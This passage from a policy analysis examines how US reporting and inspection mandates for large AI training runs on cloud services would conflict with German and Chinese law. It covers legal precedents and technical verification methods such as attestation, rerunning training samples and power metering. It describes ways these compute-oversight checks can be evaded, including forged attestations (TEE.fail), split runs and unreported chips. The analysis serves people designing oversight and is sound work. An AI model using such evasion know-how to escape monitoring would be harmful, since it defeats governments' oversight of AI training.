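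Asking the local authorities takes little effort and shows good faith. If they approve the disclosure, the conflict disappears. If they refuse, the provider has better evidence for an American judge, but official letters failed to persuade the courts in the banks and OVHcloud cases. Asking can also cause delay, since the German procedure can take a month and the Chinese one has no deadline for this kind of report.

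The customer's consent would solve more than any of these. It is an exception to the US ban on giving customer records to the government, and it removes most objections based on trade secrets or confidentiality. A provider could write it into the contract for any reservation above a certain size, but some customers would refuse and the provider would lose their business. A customer also cannot waive Article 36, Germany's defence interests or the privacy rights of the people in its training data. In BSA (2024), the software industry's trade body goes further and recommends that customers report their own runs. This spares the provider, but it removes the independent check that made governments interested in cloud companies.

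Suspending the run would cost the provider about $1.2 million a day in lost rent at the assumed price. The customer could take its last saved copy of the model to another provider, if it could find 20,000 chips there. Suspension does not necessarily end the duty to report what has already happened. It would also confirm European fears that American companies can switch off their customers. A provider would be wiser to refuse the booking at the start.

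Selling or separating the foreign business works, but it is slow and expensive. Under arrangements like S3NS and 21Vianet, the American company gives up most of the revenue and the customer relationship, keeps a licence fee, and has to trust another company to run its software. Few providers would do this in Europe just to avoid reporting the size of some training runs, but they would have a much stronger reason if they had to hand over model weights.

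### Whether training would move to sovereign clouds

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on its 2024 proposal, Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers*. Several trade bodies predicted that customers would leave. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, argued that making customers wait for identity checks would make foreign clouds more attractive. Eleven associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and one representing German industry, argued in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that foreign customers might think American providers were collecting personal data to share with the police, which could damage trust and strain the EU–US arrangement for transferring personal data.

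If the trade bodies are right, a US mandate might cover less and less training as customers moved regulated work to services that American officials could not inspect. The table partly supports this concern, because S3NS has the records and is outside the mandate. But the trade bodies represent companies that would have borne the cost of the rule, and they offered no measurements of how many customers would move.

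Few large runs are likely to leave. European-owned services may not have enough chips, and moving to Amazon's sovereign cloud would not take a customer outside the mandate, because Amazon still owns it. American developers would also gain little by moving, since Congress could require reports from them directly. BIS applied its November 2026 rule to chips in third countries, and it could do the same with reporting if enough training moved.

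How far companies would go to avoid an inspection depends largely on its depth. A report at depth 2 reveals only the size and length of the run, and few companies would rebuild their computing arrangements to hide that. A demand for weights threatens a company's main asset, so companies would pay much more to avoid it, and providers would have a reason to build the capacity.

Some evidence may come when the November rule's deadline for existing operators passes in February 2027. The number of large Chinese customers that leave those operators will give a first indication, though an imperfect one, because a Chinese company facing a refusal has a stronger reason to leave than a German company facing a report.

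### Whether basic records are enough

The opposite argument is that the conflict hardly matters, because depths 1 and 2 meet most safety needs and local law rarely forbids them. The claim about local law is mostly right for ordinary European regions, and the objections that trade bodies raised in 2024 also support it. CCIA warned of a clash with the GDPR's rule that companies should collect no more personal data than they need, and BSA wanted providers to keep records for at most 90 days instead of two years. These are real difficulties for identity checks, but collecting fewer personal details and keeping records for less time would do much to solve them. Neither CCIA document mentions the Data Act, which did not yet apply.

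The claim is wrong about China, where Article 36 forbids unapproved disclosure at every depth. It remains uncertain for Amazon's sovereign cloud until a court or the European Commission settles what Article 32 covers. The eleven associations suggested limiting the reports on AI training to customers from "countries of concern". That would exempt the German company, but it would also leave the US government unable to see large European runs.

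The safety half of the claim depends on what the government wants to know. Names and chip-hours are enough to find the few companies that could be training a leading model and to decide whom to question. But BSA, which supports a threshold based on computing power, says that providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers are doing when they use large amounts of computing power. Power readings could help providers tell, but those readings belong to depth 3.

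Even the 2024 proposal would have required more than basic records. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that providers would have had to describe the tools they use to detect the training of a dangerous model, and to report a run even if they recognized the risk only after it had started. The proposal would also have required information about customers' training and security practices, which providers do not readily know, according to the CCIA letter. A provider would have to get this information from the customer, and officials who doubted it would need telemetry or access to the run to check it.

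## Arrangements that could let both governments accept an inspection

The United States has demanded records from inside other countries before, and several of those disputes ended in a procedure that both governments could accept. American inspectors now review audits of Chinese companies in China, and the EU lets the US Treasury obtain European payment data after a European agency checks each request. No such arrangement covers AI training runs. An agreement with the EU to verify the size of a run looks feasible, because a local authority could report the size without exposing any code. Agreement with China would be harder to reach. Methods for checking the contents of a run without revealing them are still at the research stage.

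### Audits of Chinese companies

A company that sells shares in the United States needs an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects those auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions. For over a decade, Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because of China's state-secrets laws, according to DLA Piper (2022). An auditor's working papers, the notes and evidence behind its opinion, can contain a lot of sensitive detail about a state-owned company.

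Congress responded in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB found three years in a row that China was obstructing its inspections, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would ban trading in the shares of companies that used the uninspected auditors. Congress later cut the period to two years. China could still refuse inspections, but its companies would then lose access to American investors.

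The PCAOB and Chinese authorities signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the board chooses which firms and audits to inspect "without consultation with, nor input from, Chinese authorities". Its inspectors see complete working papers, keep what they need, and can interview everyone involved in an audit. China's securities regulator said the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the difference probably made it easier for each side to sign.

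The PCAOB carried out the first inspections in Hong Kong, where 32 staff spent nine weeks and examined eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB resets the clock on delisting for China based companies*. Accounting Today's *PCAOB gives China a passing grade on inspection access — for now* reports that the teams were more than twice the usual size and that their selections included state-owned enterprises and sensitive industries that had been off limits. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which reset the countdown to a trading ban.

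The inspectors had enough access to find serious problems. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. It said such rates were normal for a first inspection. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

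The agreement is still working four years later, though American officials have doubts about it. In February 2026 the SEC's chair told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Enforcement has continued slowly. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*, describes a July order that revoked a Hong Kong firm's registration. In October the PCAOB's chairman became the first head of the board to visit mainland China and watched an inspection in Shanghai (Caixin, 2026, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the visit as an effort to preserve the 2022 agreement.

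This is the best evidence that China will admit American inspectors and let them choose their targets. It required only a protocol between regulators, not a treaty, so Chinese ministries could presumably approve inspections of training runs under Article 36 in the same way. The United States has comparable leverage, since Chinese developers want American chips as much as Chinese companies wanted American investors.

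But the most sensitive companies could avoid inspection by delisting. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A Chinese developer working for the armed forces could similarly train on Chinese chips and stay outside any agreement. The possible harm from theft is also greater than with audit working papers, whose theft embarrasses a company, because stolen weights give the thief a working model.

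### European payment data

SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over messages stored on its American server, to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a full copy of its messages in both Europe and the United States until the end of 2009. It then reorganised its network so that many European messages stayed in Europe, much as a cloud provider does when it offers data residency.

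The Treasury still wanted those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement, mainly over privacy, but accepted a revised one that took effect on 1 August 2010. The text, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010), creates this procedure:

1. The Treasury serves an order on SWIFT under US law and sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. The order must specify the categories of data, justify them and be as narrow as possible.
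2. Europol checks the order against those requirements. Once Europol confirms it, the order is binding in the EU as well as the United States.
3. SWIFT sends the data itself, so American officials never enter its systems. The agreement then treats SWIFT as having complied with EU law on the transfer.
4. Treasury analysts may search the data only if they have evidence linking the target to terrorism. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can block a search.

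The third step would be worth the most to a cloud provider, because it would remove the risk of being punished in Europe for obeying an American order.

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. Europol received 33 requests and took two days on average to check each one, far less than the month that Article 32 of the Data Act allows for an opinion. The overseers checked all 29,807 searches, queried 697 and blocked 114, or about 0.4%, because the search terms were too broad. The low rate could mean that the analysts searched carefully or that the overseers were lenient. The review team picked 20 searches to examine and found no breaches, although it could not see some classified details.

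Europol's check has been weaker than the overseers'. EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* describes a March 2011 inspection report that found the American requests too abstract for Europol to tell whether they were narrow enough. Europol received much of the supporting information orally. By 2019 the process had improved, and the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2019) found that Europol managed it well overall. However, Europol still took the Treasury's word that an annual analysis justified the data requested, without seeing the analysis. Nobody checked that Europol and SWIFT had received the same request.

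Part of the problem is that the programme needs a large pool of data to search. In Statewatch's *EU-USA COOPERATION*, Europol's supervisory body describes a "massive, regular" transfer of data that is hard to reconcile with the duty to keep requests narrow. A programme that collected telemetry from every European cluster to look for hidden training would have the same problem. Leaving the readings in Europe and sending only answers about particular runs would be safer.

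The EU also gets a lot in return. During the same three years, European authorities asked the Treasury for 508 searches and received 47,845 leads. An agreement on training runs would need to offer the EU a similar benefit, such as information about runs in American data centres that produce models for sale in Europe. By its own terms, the SWIFT agreement sets no precedent for "any other form of data", so the United States could not claim a similar deal as a right, though the two sides could still choose to copy it.

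### End-use visits and tax reports

The United States also sends officials abroad to check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. China regards an unsupervised visit by a foreign official as an infringement of its sovereignty. Under a 2004 understanding, its Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and accompanies the American officer. The ministry can therefore block a check by delaying it, and many checks stalled during the pandemic.

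In October 2022, BIS set governments a 60-day deadline to allow its checks. If a government missed the deadline, BIS would put the company due to be checked on its Unverified List, which restricts exports to it, and after another 60 days could move it to the much stricter Entity List. BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day. By mid-December, the ministry had allowed enough checks for BIS to remove about two dozen Chinese companies.

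On a visit like this, an officer can confirm that 20,000 chips are in the declared building but cannot tell what they are computing by walking past the racks. The precedent is therefore more useful for counting hardware than for inspecting a training run.

Under FATCA, a US tax law passed in 2010, foreign banks had to report their American customers to the US tax authority or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. European banks objected that privacy law forbade them to comply. The usual solution was an agreement between governments under which banks report to their own country's tax authority, which passes the data to the US. Germany signed one in 2013. China agreed on terms in 2014 but does not appear to have brought them into force.

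FATCA shows that companies can be required to report through a local authority even when no particular customer is under suspicion. Its data transfers are still disputed in Europe, where Belgium's data protection authority has twice found that they breach EU privacy law and a court annulled the first decision. Reports on training runs would be easier to defend because they need hardly any personal data.

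### A CLOUD Act agreement with the EU

In September 2019, the EU and the United States opened talks on an agreement under the CLOUD Act. They resumed the talks in 2023, once the EU had settled its own rules on electronic evidence, but have not concluded a deal. Early in the talks, the EU wanted a single agreement for all its members, while American negotiators preferred a framework with separate national agreements.

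An agreement would remove much of the legal conflict over criminal evidence. Prosecutors investigating an unlicensed rental of chips in Frankfurt could probably use the agreement. Britain's agreement defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the maximum for a wilful export violation is much longer.

A CLOUD Act agreement on crime would not cover a safety inspection of the German company's run, because training a large model is not a crime. The Act also requires orders from the foreign partner to name a specific person, account or device, and the EU would be unlikely to accept looser terms for American orders. Congress could make it a crime to leave a large run unreported, but investigators would still need to suspect a particular run. The agreement could therefore help enforce an inspection mandate after someone broke it, but it could not supply the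 routine reports.

### A dedicated agreement on training runs

An international agreement written for training runs would be the clearest way to satisfy Article 32. Negotiators could combine the best parts of the earlier settlements:

- The US government chooses which large runs to ask about and gives its reasons, as the PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect.
- A European body checks the request within a few days and sees the evidence behind it, which Europol did not always do.
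- A confirmed request binds the provider on both sides of the Atlantic, and a provider that answers it has complied with EU law.
- The answer goes to Washington, while the underlying readings stay in Europe.
- The EU can ask the same questions about runs in the United States.

Under an agreement, the requests would no longer have to meet the separate condition that an order be specific. The two sides could even agree to automatic reports on every run above 10²⁶ operations. The agreement would still have to respect fundamental rights. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because parts of it interfered with those rights more than necessary. A report of chip-hours would be much less likely to be blocked than a transfer of training data, which contains personal information about millions of people.

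An agreement should also address certification by stating that a provider does not lose its recognition under the draft Cloud and AI Development Act by answering a confirmed request.

How quickly governments reach an agreement depends on political will. For SWIFT, the Council authorised negotiations on 11 May 2010 and the agreement took effect less than three months later, partly because the US Treasury had already lost access to data. The talks on criminal evidence, which lack that pressure, have lasted seven years. Negotiations on training runs would probably move slowly until the United States had a mandate to enforce.

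### The European Commission as local inspector

The US government could also rely on an inspector that already has power over the developer, and the obvious candidate in the EU is the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint outside experts and require access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

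The Commission should learn of the German company's run early. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the earlier examples. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that it will. At the German company's rate:

10²⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 14.5 days

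The developer's technical documentation must also state the amount of computing used and the training time. The Commission can therefore get the facts at depths 1 and 2 from the developer without asking the cloud provider, but it has no independent check on them. The AI Act does not require cloud providers to report their customers' training runs.

The Act's coverage has other gaps. It excludes military models and most research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could accept that it must notify the Commission of a training run but argue that any evaluation must wait until the model is on the market. A model that a company trains only for internal use may never fall under the rules.

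The Commission can share some of this with Washington today. It has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, from which the US government could learn who had trained one. The Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only where necessary, in line with international agreements, and under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. No such arrangement with the United States appears to exist. If the two sides made one, the Commerce Department would be a better fit than an intelligence agency, because the clause refers to regulatory authorities.

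Reporting to the Commission would also avoid an obstacle in American law. The Stored Communications Act limits when providers can give customer records to a "governmental entity", but that term covers only federal, state and local bodies in the United States. An American provider could therefore give the Commission a customer's rental records, but not the contents of the account, without breaching the Act. A customer might still challenge a scheme that existed only to send those records back to the US government.

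The United States might not accept the Commission's findings, because American officials might suspect the Commission of going easy on a European developer. European officials might suspect the Americans of using inspections to learn about competitors. If the US government chose the runs and the Commission examined them, neither side could control the whole process. The US government is much less likely to rely on a Chinese inspector. It spent a decade insisting on its own access to Chinese audits, which matter less to national security than a leading AI model.

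### Technical methods that leave the data in place

Technical methods can reduce how much each side has to trust the other. The table compares four of them.

| Method | What it can prove | Readiness | EU objections | Chinese objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of size only | Roughly how much computing a customer used | Usable now | Removes most trade-secret concerns; a general duty would still need an agreement | Even a single number needs approval |
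| Attestation | Which software a particular machine loaded | On sale for small systems, unproven on thousands of chips | Keeps code and weights private; leaves dependence on American chip makers | Keeps contents private; distrust of American chips remains |
| Rerunning samples of the training | That the declared run took place and used the computing claimed | Small laboratory models | Only a local auditor sees the contents | Contents can stay in China, but results need approval |
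| Joint inspection on site | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Familiar from other fields, untried for training runs | Host's consent settles the territorial objection; trade secrets need protection | Ministries must consent; military sites would stay closed |

A report of size is the simplest. The provider gives a local inspector its rental records and the chips' utilisation readings, and the inspector tells the US government only whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Electricity gives the inspector a rough check. If the 20,000 chips drew no more than 14 megawatts, as H100s would, then the whole run could use at most:

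14 megawatts × 3,480 hours ≈ 48,700 megawatt-hours

Cooling and other equipment would add to this, but a bill for twice as much would suggest that the site had chips the provider hadn't reported. A single inspector for the whole EU could also add up different providers' reports to catch a customer that split its run between two of them.

### Attested software

Attestation can provide more detailed information. A local auditor reads the German company's training program and records its fingerprint. During the run, the hardware signs statements that it has loaded a program with that fingerprint. The program could include a small counter that adds up the operations and signs the total. The US government would check the signatures and learn the total without seeing the code, data or weights.

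The signature proves which program a machine loaded, but not that the program is safe, so someone has to read the program first. The signature also provides no information about machines that send no statement. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) tested the idea on finished models by running safety tests inside protected hardware, so that an auditor could trust the results without receiving the weights. Testing a finished model this way is much easier than monitoring thousands of chips for five months.

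The hardware's security can also be broken. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. They could then forge attestations from the server, including ones about its Nvidia AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud operator has. Attestation alone is therefore weak evidence if the provider is dishonest, though seals and cameras controlled by a local inspector would help.

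The arrangement also depends on the chip maker, which installs the signing keys. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. A Chinese ministry would be unlikely to accept American chips as a neutral source of evidence, and American officials would distrust Chinese chips just as much.

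### Rerunning parts of the training

A local auditor can also test a developer's account of a run by repeating pieces of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one version. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights during training and gives the inspector a fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the weights, but the developer can't change a saved copy later without changing its fingerprint. After the run, the inspector picks some intervals between saved copies at random. The auditor starts from the copy at the beginning of each interval, trains on the same data, and checks that the result matches the next copy.

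Suppose the German company saves a copy every hour, which makes 3,480 intervals, and secretly used the cluster for something else during 5% of them. If the auditor reruns 60 intervals, the chance of catching at least one false record is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

At the assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, those 60 hours on 20,000 chips would cost $3 million, about 1.7% of the cost of the run. If only 1% of the records were false, the same test would catch the company 45% of the time.

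The main technical problem is that two honest runs of the same training rarely match exactly. Chips add numbers in slightly different orders, which causes small rounding differences that grow as training continues. An inspector who tolerates these differences could miss some cheating. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed the differences by recording how the first machine rounded its numbers. This method reproduced training exactly, but the largest model tested had 117 million weights, while leading models have thousands of times as many.

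A purely mathematical proof would avoid giving the auditor the weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for a model with 10 million weights in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, so the method is far from practical for a large run.

Rerunning samples has a clear legal advantage in Europe, because a German auditor bound by confidentiality could do the work in Germany and send only the verdict abroad. In China, the auditor would probably answer to the Chinese government, and the United States would have to trust the auditor's result. American officials could choose which intervals to rerun after the developer had handed over the fingerprints, but someone would still have to watch the rerun.

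The arrangements above would not reveal an undeclared training run. To find one, an inspector needs measurements from the building, such as its power draw. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining several largely independent methods, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They expect that governments could eventually check each other's compliance this way, but warn that many of the devices do not exist yet or have had no serious testing.

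### Joint inspection on site

A joint inspection would bring officials from both governments into the data centre. They could count the chips, check how the machines are connected, fit a power meter that both sides had already examined, and watch an auditor rerun part of the training. The German company's cluster would have about 2,500 servers with eight chips each, so a small team could check it in a few days. The code and weights could stay in the building.

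German officials would have to agree to American colleagues working on their territory. The visit would also need rules on what the visitors may see, because the physical layout of a cluster can be a trade secret. The provider could cover unrelated equipment or let only the German officials see the most sensitive parts. Inspectors would see only one day of activity, so they would have to leave a sealed meter behind to learn what happened during the other 144 days.

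In China, a joint inspection would need the Ministry of Commerce's consent if it concerned export controls, and probably approval under Article 36 before any finding left the country. The ministries have experience with both, from end-use visits and audits. The PCAOB first inspected in Hong Kong and only later in Shanghai, and a first inspection of a Chinese training run might also start outside the mainland. A data centre in Malaysia that needs a US licence to serve a large Chinese customer would be a realistic place to try, because the records are already there and the operator has a strong reason to agree.
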